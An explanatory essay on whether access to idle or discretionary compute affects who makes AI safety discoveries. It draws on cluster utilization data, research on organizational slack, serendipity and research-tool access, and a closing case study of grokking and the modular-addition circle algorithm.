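# How access to idle compute shapes who makes safety-relevant discoveries

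## What idle compute is and who holds it

Compute is the processing capacity needed to train, run and study AI models, including both the chips and time on them. Most of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer's question or to test how the model behaves.

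AI safety research needs computing power both to train models and to run them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A typical experiment trains an existing model a little further on a small set of chosen examples, then compares its behaviour before and after. Interpretability research looks inside a trained model to find out why it produces the outputs it does, usually by running it on a large amount of text and recording its internal activity. These experiments can need anything from a single GPU to hundreds. The companies that own or rent most of the suitable chips acquired them chiefly to build and sell models, so part of safety research has run on capacity that was left over, on loan or loosely supervised. Whether this affects who makes the discoveries depends first on which capacity counts as left over.

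### Idle, free, lent and reserved

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. It defines idle compute as capacity that is switched off or not in use, and lists hot spares (machines ready to replace ones that fail), downtime, and new racks that have not started work. This list seems to exclude a GPU that someone has reserved but is barely using.

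Discretionary compute is capacity a researcher may use without having justified the particular experiment in advance. The number of idle machines is a poor guide to how much of it exists. A hot spare in a company's training cluster sits idle all day, but the company's own researchers may not use it. When a doctoral student leaves an experiment running over a weekend on her group's own GPUs, the processors are busy, but she can use every hour on them as she likes.

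Earmarked compute is capacity that its owner has reserved for a named purpose, such as safety research. It can be as tightly controlled as any other compute. A researcher who has to write a proposal and wait for a panel's decision has access to earmarked compute but very little discretion over it.

Preemptible compute is capacity that the owner lends or sells cheaply but can take back at any time. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes how this works at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, on a shared cluster of 155,410 GPUs. A department that has reserved GPUs can mark them as on standby for a few hours for a rebate, and the scheduler places another department's cheaper job on them. When the first department wants its GPUs back, the system sends the cheaper job a termination signal. The job has up to 60 seconds to save its progress and shut down, and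 takes 13 seconds on average. It can resume later from its last checkpoint, so the borrower loses only the work done since then.

At Alibaba, 98.6% of batch inference ran on preemptible compute, but only 0.4% of interactive development did, because developers needed machines that would not disappear mid-session. Preemptible compute may therefore be a poor substitute for discretionary compute in exploratory work, even though it suits long, repetitive jobs that save their progress.

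### Why clusters never run full

Some compute sits idle as spares for machines that break. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had hundreds of unexpected interruptions, most of them from hardware faults, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. One dead machine can halt a training run that spans thousands, so operators keep spares ready to take over. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance's engineers size their pool of spares from each machine's historical failure rate. They treat failures as independent, so the number of simultaneous failures follows a binomial distribution. For example, if 1,000 machines each have a one-in-500 chance of failing on a given day, two fail on an average day, and six spares are enough on all but about one day in 200. By this estimate, spares are a small part of a fleet.

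Uneven demand also leaves a lot of compute idle. *Borrowing the Night*, an engineering post from the AI video company Runway, reports that demand at night can fall below half the daytime peak. A company with enough GPUs for the peak therefore has a surplus every night, and Runway lends its surplus to its researchers until demand rises again. Modal, a cloud company, keeps buffer capacity for sudden bursts of customers' work, and Mancuso's *Recycling the World Computer* reports early results from training language models on it.

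New hardware also takes time to generate revenue. In May 2025, the cloud provider CoreWeave said this took about three months from delivery, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had cut the time to weeks.

Scheduling is the least intuitive cause of idle compute. If a two-GPU job runs on an eight-GPU machine, the other six GPUs are useless to anyone who needs all eight. A machine may also have free GPUs but no free ordinary processors to feed them data. Large jobs run best when all their GPUs share a network switch, but free GPUs tend to be scattered. Li and colleagues calculated that Alibaba's idle A100s, a common Nvidia model, had room for eight 128-GPU jobs if location did not matter, but none if every GPU in a job had to share a switch.

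The amount of idle capacity depends on how it is measured. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) recorded activity ten times a second on a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024. Overall GPU compute utilization was 29%, but the median wait for a job that needed more than one GPU was two days. The median wait for a single GPU was nearly two hours, and 95% of jobs used only one. Part of the problem was that the scheduler plans around users' estimates of how long their jobs will run, and only about a fifth of those estimates were within a factor of two.

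Much of that unused capacity was in GPUs that someone had already reserved. Half the jobs kept less than 5% of a GPU's computing units busy on average. The standard monitoring tool doesn't show this, because it can report 100% utilization for a job that occupies only one of an A100's 108 units.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, distinguished two kinds of idle time on an academic cluster of 756 GPUs in February and March 2026. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time that users held them. For 24% of the time no program was loaded, in some cases because the job was still downloading a model. For the remaining 15% a program was loaded but did almost nothing.

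Company figures vary just as much with the definition. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, cite a review that puts utilization at 25 to 50% in production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft and elsewhere. In Alibaba's records, they found that 52.7% of job executions received enough GPUs but never became ready to run. Most of those records are batch inference, and about 92% of training jobs did become ready. Li and colleagues report 93% for Alibaba, compared with 68% without preemptible jobs, but they count a GPU as used once a job has claimed it. Services answering live requests on the same cluster used a median of 6% of their GPUs' computing units.

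None of these are the clusters where companies train their largest models. Li and colleagues exclude that training because it usually runs on dedicated hardware, and the idle share at a laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for around 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. That leaves more than half for everyone else, probably including smaller model developers, firms running models that anyone can download, and social media companies running recommendation systems. This group also includes universities, but it is mostly other businesses.

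Installation lag accounts for much of the width of the 20-to-30% range. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equal in computing power to about 20 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, the usual unit of comparison. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to come into use, or about 12 million if they take two. The other 4 to 8 million had been sold but were not yet running, roughly like Dean and Larsen's new racks but on a world scale, though some were probably still with server builders.

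Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives separate medians in H100-equivalents for December 2025:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
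| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and about half of 12 million.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Firms with surplus compute can readily rent it out. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

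Employees of these labs probably have an advantage over outsiders mainly because they can use compute budgeted for research, rather than because they can use idle compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for inference. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Staff can presumably use some of that compute fairly freely, though the published estimates do not show how much.

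### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs and 7% of its capacity is idle. The 7% is the idle share in a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen made up to show the format, so nothing below describes a real company. (Alibaba's 93% allocation happens to leave the same 7% unclaimed, which at least makes the figure plausible.) A year has 8,760 hours:

- the lab has 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million GPU-hours a year, of which 7%, or about 61 million, go unused;
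- an academic with four GPUs, a number in line with what academics report in surveys, has 4 × 8,760, or about 35,000.

The ratio is 1,750 to 1. It compares what the lab wastes with everything the academic has.

However, far fewer than 61 million hours could go to other users. Almost anyone could use the hours if they came from 7,000 GPUs standing empty all year, but hardly anyone could if they came in ten-minute gaps between jobs, since loading a large model can use up much of each gap. Hot spares have to be free the moment something fails, and new racks may still lack power or a working network.

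Security is a second obstacle. A lab's machines may share storage and networks with unreleased models and customers' data, and a lab has good reason to keep strangers' code away from both. Lending also takes engineering work. Runway wrote a dedicated controller just to lend GPUs to its own staff, and Alibaba needed a rebate scheme and a new scheduler to move capacity between its own departments. Lending to outsiders would take more work, and engineers' time is also scarce. The hours aren't free to the lender either. One-year rentals of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that price, 61 million hours would be worth more than $120 million, although interruptible hours sell for less.

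The ratio also overstates how much compute the academic uses. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected average utilization below 30% for university machines that each belong to one researcher, with intense use during training runs and almost none between them. At that rate, only about 10,000 of the 35,000 hours would be used. But the academic's unused hours differ from the lab's because the academic can use them right away for any experiment.

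If access of that kind matters to safety research, it should affect three things. The first is who makes the discoveries, since some people can start an experiment on a hunch while others have to apply or pay. The second is how much sooner a finding arrives because the machines were available, given that somebody else might have reached it a few months later anyway. The third is which questions researchers take up, since those with four GPUs may choose problems that fit on four GPUs.

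## What is known about spare resources and chance discovery outside AI

Researchers outside AI have studied spare resources for more than sixty years. Management scholars have asked whether companies with surplus money and staff innovate more than lean ones. Economists have examined what students do with free weeks, and what scientists do when an expensive research tool becomes cheap. Historians and sociologists have collected cases of accidental discovery. Very little of this work concerns idle machines, and the evidence for some of the best-known stories is weak.

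### Surplus as seed money or as waste

Organizational slack means resources beyond the minimum an organization needs for its current output. Even very successful firms keep some, although in the simplest economic theory competition should force every firm to run at the lowest possible cost. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that slack is useful. In a passage quoted in Suzuki's *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (2013), they say it can fund projects that "would not be approved in the face of scarcity", as long as some part of the firm strongly backs them.

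When money is tight, rival managers criticize any proposal with an uncertain return, and it tends to lose to a safer one. With a surplus, the firm can pay for both. Suzuki also distinguishes searching for a solution to a current problem from searching because the firm can afford to. A manufacturer that misses its output target will look for faults on the production line, while one with a surplus may let an engineer try a material that no customer has asked for. Suzuki therefore expects slack to increase exploratory work and reduce improvements to existing products, because a firm with a surplus is under less pressure to fix problems.

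The economist Edith Penrose gave a different reason why spare resources might lead to innovation. A firm has already paid for its idle staff and machines, so putting them to a new use costs almost nothing extra, and managers look for one. *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort* (Malen, 2015) tested this idea using data on 2,231 US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Firms with more spare staff and equipment put more effort into research and development (R&D), and the link was stronger in firms that also had spare cash. Putting idle GPUs to use also takes money, because engineers have to spend time making them available to others.

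Agency theorists take the opposing view that slack is waste. They distrust the freedom that Cyert and March valued, because managers may not use it in the owners' interest. On this view, managers spend slack on nicer offices, unrelated acquisitions and pet projects, and they keep failing projects alive because nothing forces them to stop. Owners have trouble detecting this because no budget ties the surplus to a purpose.

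The kind of slack also matters. Cash is "unabsorbed" slack, which a firm can put to almost any use, while excess machine capacity is "absorbed" slack, which is built into the firm's operations and harder to redirect. A company's hot spares look like absorbed slack, but discretionary compute is closer to cash, at least for the researcher who holds it. Most studies of slack measure money, so their results probably apply better to discretionary compute than to idle machines.

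### The inverse U

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that innovation rises with slack, levels off and then falls, in an inverse U. They reasoned that a department with almost no slack can't risk experiments that might fail. As slack grows, the department experiments more, but its managers also become less disciplined about starting and continuing projects.

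They tested this by surveying 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. Company accounts rarely show slack directly, so they asked managers how far output would fall if the department lost 10% of its annual operating budget. They took a smaller expected drop to mean more slack. They defined innovation broadly, as any policy, structure, method, product or market opportunity that the unit's manager considered new, so even a better procedure for paying suppliers could count.

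The answers fitted the predicted curve. A follow-up for managers, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997), argued that firms should ask how much slack is best instead of whether it is good.

The falling half of the curve is the less certain half. Researchers usually test for an inverse U by fitting an equation of this form:

innovation = a + b × slack − c × slack²

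If b and c are both positive, the curve peaks where slack equals b/(2c). Suppose b is 4 and c is 0.5, so that the peak comes at a score of 4 on a five-point scale. If only a dozen departments score above 4, whether the data show innovation falling or only levelling off depends on those dozen. Herold, Jayaraman and Narayanaswamy (2006) raised this problem, noting that the evidence for harm at high levels of slack depends on a small number of outliers. The distinction matters when deciding how much slack to allow, because extra slack is only wasteful under diminishing returns but reduces innovation under a true inverse U.

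The survey data have other weaknesses. Managers reported both slack and innovation, so a manager with an overly favorable view of the department could have overstated both. Slack may also result from successful innovation rather than cause it. The data came from only two companies, which is weak evidence for a general law.

Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, dealt with some of this by replacing the survey with financial data on US firms publicly traded between 1993 and 2011. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in the same year. They found a similar relationship between financial slack and R&D investment, including during economic downturns. However, both sides of the original argument would expect a firm with a surplus to spend some of it on research. They disagree about whether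 that research produces anything good, and spending figures can't settle that. Malen's study has the same limitation.

Later findings are mixed. Some studies support *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* and find a positive relationship between slack and innovation or risk-taking, but Suzuki lists others that find a negative, inverted-U or U-shaped one. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* describes two earlier meta-analyses that pooled many studies, one on innovation and the other on company performance. Both generally found that slack helped, but studies since then have conflicted. In *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship*, which covers 437 manufacturers, firms with moderately high slack of several kinds innovated most, and firms with low slack innovated least. The harm from very little slack seems better established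 than the harm from too much.

*Informal Slack in Organisations* (McDonald, 2012) draws on about 30 interviews at six UK organizations, including a distiller, a defence electronics firm and a furniture-recycling charity. McDonald asked about innovation without bringing up slack, then ended by asking interviewees what they would do first to encourage innovation if they were all-powerful. By far the most common answer was to provide time, and many specified unstructured time with no required output.

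She also found that reserved time can be lost to other work. The distiller had created a full-time post for an innovation manager, but two years later he was still trying to shed duties from his old job because the company was short of staff.

The best-known examples of slack are company programmes. MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* reports that 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and that Google credits its 20% rule with Gmail, AdSense and Google Earth. These anecdotes come from companies that have a reason to tell them, and they omit the side projects that failed. They also can't show whether the same employees would have had the same ideas without the programme.

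### What students did with free weeks

The strongest causal evidence on slack comes from university holidays. Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, studied projects on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund a product or creative work. They reasoned that students give up less by spending time on a project during a free week, when they have fewer classes and assignments to neglect.

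Their model shows why this could produce both better and worse projects. An idea has quality q, and its creator puts in effort e. The finished project is worth q × e, and the effort costs c × e²/2, where c is lower during a break. Extra effort pays until its benefit, q, equals its additional cost, c × e, so the best level of effort is q/c. Every project also requires some minimum effort. In their numerical illustration, c is 1 in a break and 2 in a working week, and the minimum effort is 3. Two ideas of different quality then fare as follows:

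- A weak idea with a quality of 2 is worth 6 at minimum effort. That effort costs 4.5 during a break, so the student goes ahead, but 9 in a working week, so the student drops it.
- A strong idea with a quality of 10 gets an effort of 5 in a working week and ends up worth 50. During a break it gets an effort of 10 and ends up worth 100.

Free time therefore adds weak projects that nobody would otherwise bother with, and it makes strong projects stronger.

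To test this, Agrawal and colleagues collected 165,410 US projects launched between April 2009 and April 2015, along with the holiday calendars of 200 leading colleges. They counted a city as on break in any week when one of those colleges within five miles of its centre had a holiday. They compared each city's break weeks with its other weeks, adjusting for nationwide changes.

College breaks added about 24 projects per 1,000 city-weeks. Agrawal and colleagues report this as a 45% increase because the average across all cities was 52 per 1,000. But that average covers 10,091 places, most of which had no new projects in most weeks. Cities with a college on break averaged 396 projects per 1,000 city-weeks and would have had about 372 without the break effect, so their increase was about 6%.

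Several checks support the idea that free time caused the increase, whatever its size. Breaks at engineering schools coincided with more technology projects but not more art projects, and the pattern was reversed at art and design schools. The whole effect came from places with an above-average share of students. Launches did not dip just before a break, as they would have if students had been holding projects back. Projects launched shortly before a break raised no more money during it, so the money did not come from students having more time to browse.

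Agrawal and colleagues also found that when colleges closed because of snow, which people can't plan for, the closures added about 40 projects per 1,000 city-weeks. A snow day is too short to invent a product and prepare a campaign, so many of these projects must have been nearly ready. Free time may therefore work at least partly by getting people to finish things.

As the model predicted, the extra projects were at both ends of the funding range. Agrawal and colleagues sorted projects into 15 bands by the money they raised. Per 1,000 city-weeks, breaks added about 9 projects in the lowest band and 31 in the top nine combined, while the five in between lost about 17. Most of the gain was in the upper half, though the estimate for the very highest band is shaky and only one of the five declines is statistically clear. Break projects also drew on a wider range of skills, and complex ones were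 more likely to have a team, perhaps because people who are free in the same week can work together.

In May 2012, after some heavily funded projects had failed to deliver, Kickstarter began requiring a working prototype and a manufacturing plan for hardware in its design and technology categories. After the change, projects with large funding goals made up a bigger share of launches during breaks in those categories, relative to other categories. Requiring a working prototype may therefore remove weak projects without discouraging ambitious ones. This requirement also differs from requiring a research proposal, because people can build a prototype before asking anyone's permission.

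The result has limited bearing on scientific discovery because students launching products are unlike scientists running experiments, and money raised from the public is a poor measure of discovery. Agrawal and colleagues also could not tell whether the projects launched during breaks were more exploratory than the rest.

### Accidents and the people who notice them

Serendipity usually means finding something valuable while looking for something else. The science policy researcher Ohid Yaqub set out a slightly wider scheme in *Serendipity: Towards a taxonomy and a theory* (2018), starting from the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton. He sorts cases by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and by what the finding turned out to solve. He named the four types after Merton, Horace Walpole (the writer who coined "serendipity"), the science adviser Vannevar Bush and the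 economist Paula Stephan. The examples below are familiar from the history of science, and historians could disagree about where some of them belong.

| Type | The researcher's aim | What turned up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A particular problem | A solution to a different problem | William Perkin tried to make quinine in 1856 and made a purple dye |
| Mertonian | A particular problem | A solution to that problem by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, trying to make rubber durable, is said to have heated it with sulphur by accident |
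| Bushian | No particular problem | A solution to a problem people already had | Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895, and doctors were soon using them to examine broken bones |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | Something whose use came later | Friedrich Reinitzer described liquid crystals in 1888, decades before anyone built a display from them |

Yaqub also describes four ways in which such findings come about. A result can stand out because a theory predicted something else. An error, such as a contaminated sample, can create conditions that nobody would have chosen. Grokking, an effect found in an experiment left running at OpenAI, is somewhat similar. A network of colleagues can pass a finding along until it reaches someone who understands it. A discovery can also depend on the observer recognizing that an odd result is worth attention.

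*The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits* (1958), by the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox, documents an unusually clear case of the observer's role in chance discovery. Two medical researchers, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, independently injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from papaya, and saw the animals' ears collapse within hours. Kellner was interested in heart muscle, and his laboratory came to use the drooping ears as a convenient test of whether a batch of papain was potent. Thomas was puzzled and examined the ears under a microscope, but he saw nothing wrong and moved on. He told Barber and Fox that he was busy with another problem that was going well, and that he had used all the rabbits he could afford.

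Some years later, Thomas repeated the injection while teaching medical students. This time he compared tissue from treated and normal ears, and saw that the cartilage in the treated ears had lost much of the material between its cells. This was a discovery because researchers had generally thought cartilage was inert. Kellner had seen the same anomaly many times but had not pursued it. Thomas had been curious from the start, but he might have found the answer years earlier if he had compared a few more rabbits.

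Penicillin followed a similar course on a larger scale. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate, but he could not purify enough of the active substance to show its value as a drug. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford took up the problem about a decade later and treated their first patient in 1941. Making Fleming's chance observation useful required a team, a laboratory and several years of work.

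Such histories show that a discovery can happen in a certain way, but not how often. Collections of chance discoveries start from successes, and people rarely record the odd results they ignore. Kellner's rabbits are an exception, but we know about them only because Thomas eventually explained them.

### Engineered mice and satellite images

Some studies have followed what happened after a scarce research tool became easier to get. One concerns genetically engineered mice used to study disease. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on mice bred to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a technique for switching off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont restricted how academics could share the mice and sought rights over later discoveries. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that made both the mice and Cre-lox much easier for academics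 to use.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of mice and academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. Each engineered mouse has a paper that introduced it, so they could track later research that built on that mouse. They compared the change in this research for mice covered by the agreements with the change over the same years for other engineered mice. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected mouse research in general, such as growing budgets.

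Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly. Murray and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from work in more diverse directions, and that new researchers entered the field. The agreements also did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, a loss that defenders of strong patents might have feared.

A related theory concerns who should control research at each stage. In a 2008 draft by Murray and colleagues, scientific freedom means that researchers control their own agenda. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, use a model in which early research goes better under this freedom, while private firms may be better at later stages, when the aim is a product. If the model is right, restrictions on a tool do the most harm early in a line of research, when nobody yet knows which questions will matter.

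The mouse case is more like access to models than access to compute, because the obstacle was permission and laboratories still had to pay for cages and staff. With satellite images, the price itself fell. The US Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. After the government handed sales to a private operator in the 1980s, an image could cost more than $4,000. The price dropped to about $600 in 1999, and the US Geological Survey made the whole archive free from 2008. The Survey had sold roughly 25,000 images in its best year of sales, and by 2010 users were downloading about 2.5 million a year.

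Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan studied how access to Landsat satellite data affects science in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020). They assembled about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors and matched them to the almost 3,000 places studied. Lower prices and looser rules on sharing raised the amount and quality of research using Landsat. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions close to home, and they introduced topics that earlier Landsat research had not covered.

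Computers and internet connections were improving over the same period, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of price. Nagaraj's *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022) provides a cleaner comparison from gold exploration. Geologists can use satellite images to spot rock formations likely to hold gold, but clouds spoiled many early images, so when a region got a usable map depended partly on luck. After a region was mapped, the rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled, and small exploration firms' share of those discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%. Large firms could already pay for their own surveys, so they probably had less to gain.

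### Discretionary time on the Hubble telescope

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope, and a panel of their peers decides which proposals to accept. But the director of the institute that runs Hubble's science programme could assign about a tenth of the time personally. In 1995 the director, Robert Williams, used his share to point the telescope at one small, apparently empty patch of sky for ten days in a row.

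Some prominent astronomers doubted this was worthwhile. John Bahcall and two colleagues had predicted in 1990 that Hubble's longest exposures would not reveal a new population of galaxies. A failure would have been embarrassing, since astronauts had repaired the telescope's flawed optics only two years earlier.

Hubble took 342 exposures over about 150 orbits that December. The combined image, known as the Hubble Deep Field, covers around one 24-millionth of the sky and contains nearly 3,000 galaxies, some so distant that their light had been travelling for most of the universe's history. Williams's team released the data to everyone within weeks, although astronomers normally kept their observations to themselves for a year. Piero Madau and colleagues soon used the image to help estimate how quickly stars had formed at different times. Other observatories then observed the same patch because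 they could combine their data with Hubble's.

None of this capacity was idle, since astronomers wanted far more time on Hubble than was available. Williams had discretion over a scarce resource, and he used it for a project that a panel might have judged too risky. He was looking for distant galaxies, so finding them was not really an accident, though he found more than many experts had expected. The Deep Field is also only one famous success, and a fair test of discretionary time would compare all the projects that directors have chosen with all those that panels have chosen. A panel might also have approved a similar image a few years later.

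### Four expectations for AI safety research

If spare compute works like other spare resources, four things should follow. The evidence behind them is uneven.

1. Slack should raise the number of unplanned experiments, up to a point. The rise has causal support from the Kickstarter study, though for student projects and not for science. For companies the evidence is correlational, and the point at which more slack becomes harmful rests on a few extreme cases. If this holds for AI, researchers with discretionary compute should run more experiments that nobody scheduled, including more bad ones.

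2. Cheaper access should bring in newcomers and more varied questions. This has the best causal evidence, from the mouse agreements and the gold maps, and the Landsat publications point the same way. It would fail for compute if free GPU-hours went mostly to people who already had plenty, or if newcomers used them to repeat what the large laboratories were doing.

3. Chance findings should need a prepared observer and the means to follow up. The support here is anecdotal. The rabbits and penicillin are well-documented histories, but nobody chose them at random. In AI, the researcher who first sees an anomaly may lack the compute or the model access to explain it, and someone else may end up doing so.

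4. An abundant resource should draw work towards questions that use it. Penrose's argument predicts this and Malen's correlations are consistent with it, while the later observations of the Hubble patch are an anecdote in its favour. No causal study described here tests it directly. For safety research, it would mean that laboratories with large clusters favour questions that need large clusters, even when a cheaper question matters as much.

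## Grokking: a small experiment left running at OpenAI

In grokking, a neural network first memorizes its training examples and fails on all others, then suddenly generalizes to new ones after much longer training on the same examples. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the effect by accident, in a network small enough to train on a single GPU. They took the name from a Robert Heinlein novel, in which to grok something is to understand it completely.

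### The forgotten run

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model has to see before it can add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), their models memorized the sums they had seen but failed on new ones. Then the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and when they came back the models could add.

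The more popular version appears in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?*, from April 2024, which quotes a September 2022 talk by the team's leader, Alethea Power: "And then one day, we got lucky. And by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to the article, the team member training the network left on vacation without stopping it, and automatic testing alerted the others to its unexpected accuracy.

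The two accounts are compatible, but the only detail they share is the accidental overrun. MIT Technology Review mentions no vacation, and Quanta Magazine does not name the person who took one. Power's team left the accident out of their paper. Stephen Welch tried to check the story for Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), a video on grokking, but could not reach the team. The overrun is therefore reasonably well supported. The vacation seems to come only from Power's talk, though it may well be true, since Power was there.

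### What the OpenAI team measured

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports the planned experiments that followed the accident. The researchers used small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had two layers and about 400,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each network on part of a table of results and tested it on the rest. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which wraps around like a clock with 97 hours, so that 96 + 2 = 1. The researchers presented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

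The grokking paper's best-known example is division modulo 97. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Within 1,000 parameter updates, it was almost perfect on that half. On the other half, it barely improved before 100,000 updates and came close to perfect only near one million, so generalizing took about 1,000 times as long as memorizing.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, networks memorized their training examples in 1,000 to 10,000 steps. When they were trained on around 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply that time by roughly five to eight. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together, so the delay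 mostly disappeared.

Forgetting to stop a run would have led to a discovery only in a fairly narrow range of settings. With the formula x³ + xy² + y, for example, no network generalized within the 100,000 steps allowed, even after training on 95% of the table, so someone who left that experiment running might have found nothing.

The thousandfold delay is also an extreme case. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, more than halved the data a network needed to generalize compared with most other adjustments. They switched it off for the million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

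### An explanation from outside the laboratories

Power and colleagues noticed that some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, but they did not work out what the networks were computing. Neel Nanda worked it out in the summer of 2022. In *Interlude*, a blog post announcing the result, he says he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and taken some time off.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the full account, *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, that August. They describe the work as independent research and thank the FTX regrantor program, in which chosen individuals gave out grants funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nanda admits that he did the project because he was on holiday and got hooked, and that he worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards.

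The published accounts do not include the name of the processor he used, but the project needed very little computing power. He released the code as a notebook for Colab, Google's service for running programs in a web browser, and recommended the problem to beginners partly because it is easy to do there. His network had one layer and, judging by its published dimensions, about 227,000 parameters. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. With weight decay, it generalized after about 10,000 steps, a hundredth as many as in OpenAI's showcase run.

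The work mainly required Nanda's time. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2023), he said he stared at the network's parameters for a week and a half before he understood them, then spent another week or two refining the explanation. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the algorithm independently.

The blogger dmm (2022), in *Grokking is (more or less) solved*, cited Nanda's project as an example of important work by people "on the edge" of alignment start-ups. Nanda had close ties to one of them, Anthropic. He credited his skills largely to its interpretability team and the team's leader, Chris Olah, who had mentored him. His holiday project was inexpensive partly because the company had already paid for this training. The team had studied models with up to 13 billion parameters, too large for an individual to train on a free notebook. Tom Lieberum, another independent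 researcher, had already simplified the network and spotted the repeating patterns in it.

### Addition on a circle

If the numbers from 0 to P − 1 sit evenly around a circle, adding two of them means adding their angles. Sums that are too large go past the starting point and wrap around without any extra work. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the peer-reviewed version of the research, describe three steps:

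1. The network converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/P, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
2. It combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The answer with the highest score wins.

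A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since P is prime, that happens here only when c is the right answer.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°, apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The middle column below gives the score for each possible answer, and the last column adds a second circle with k = 2.

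| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

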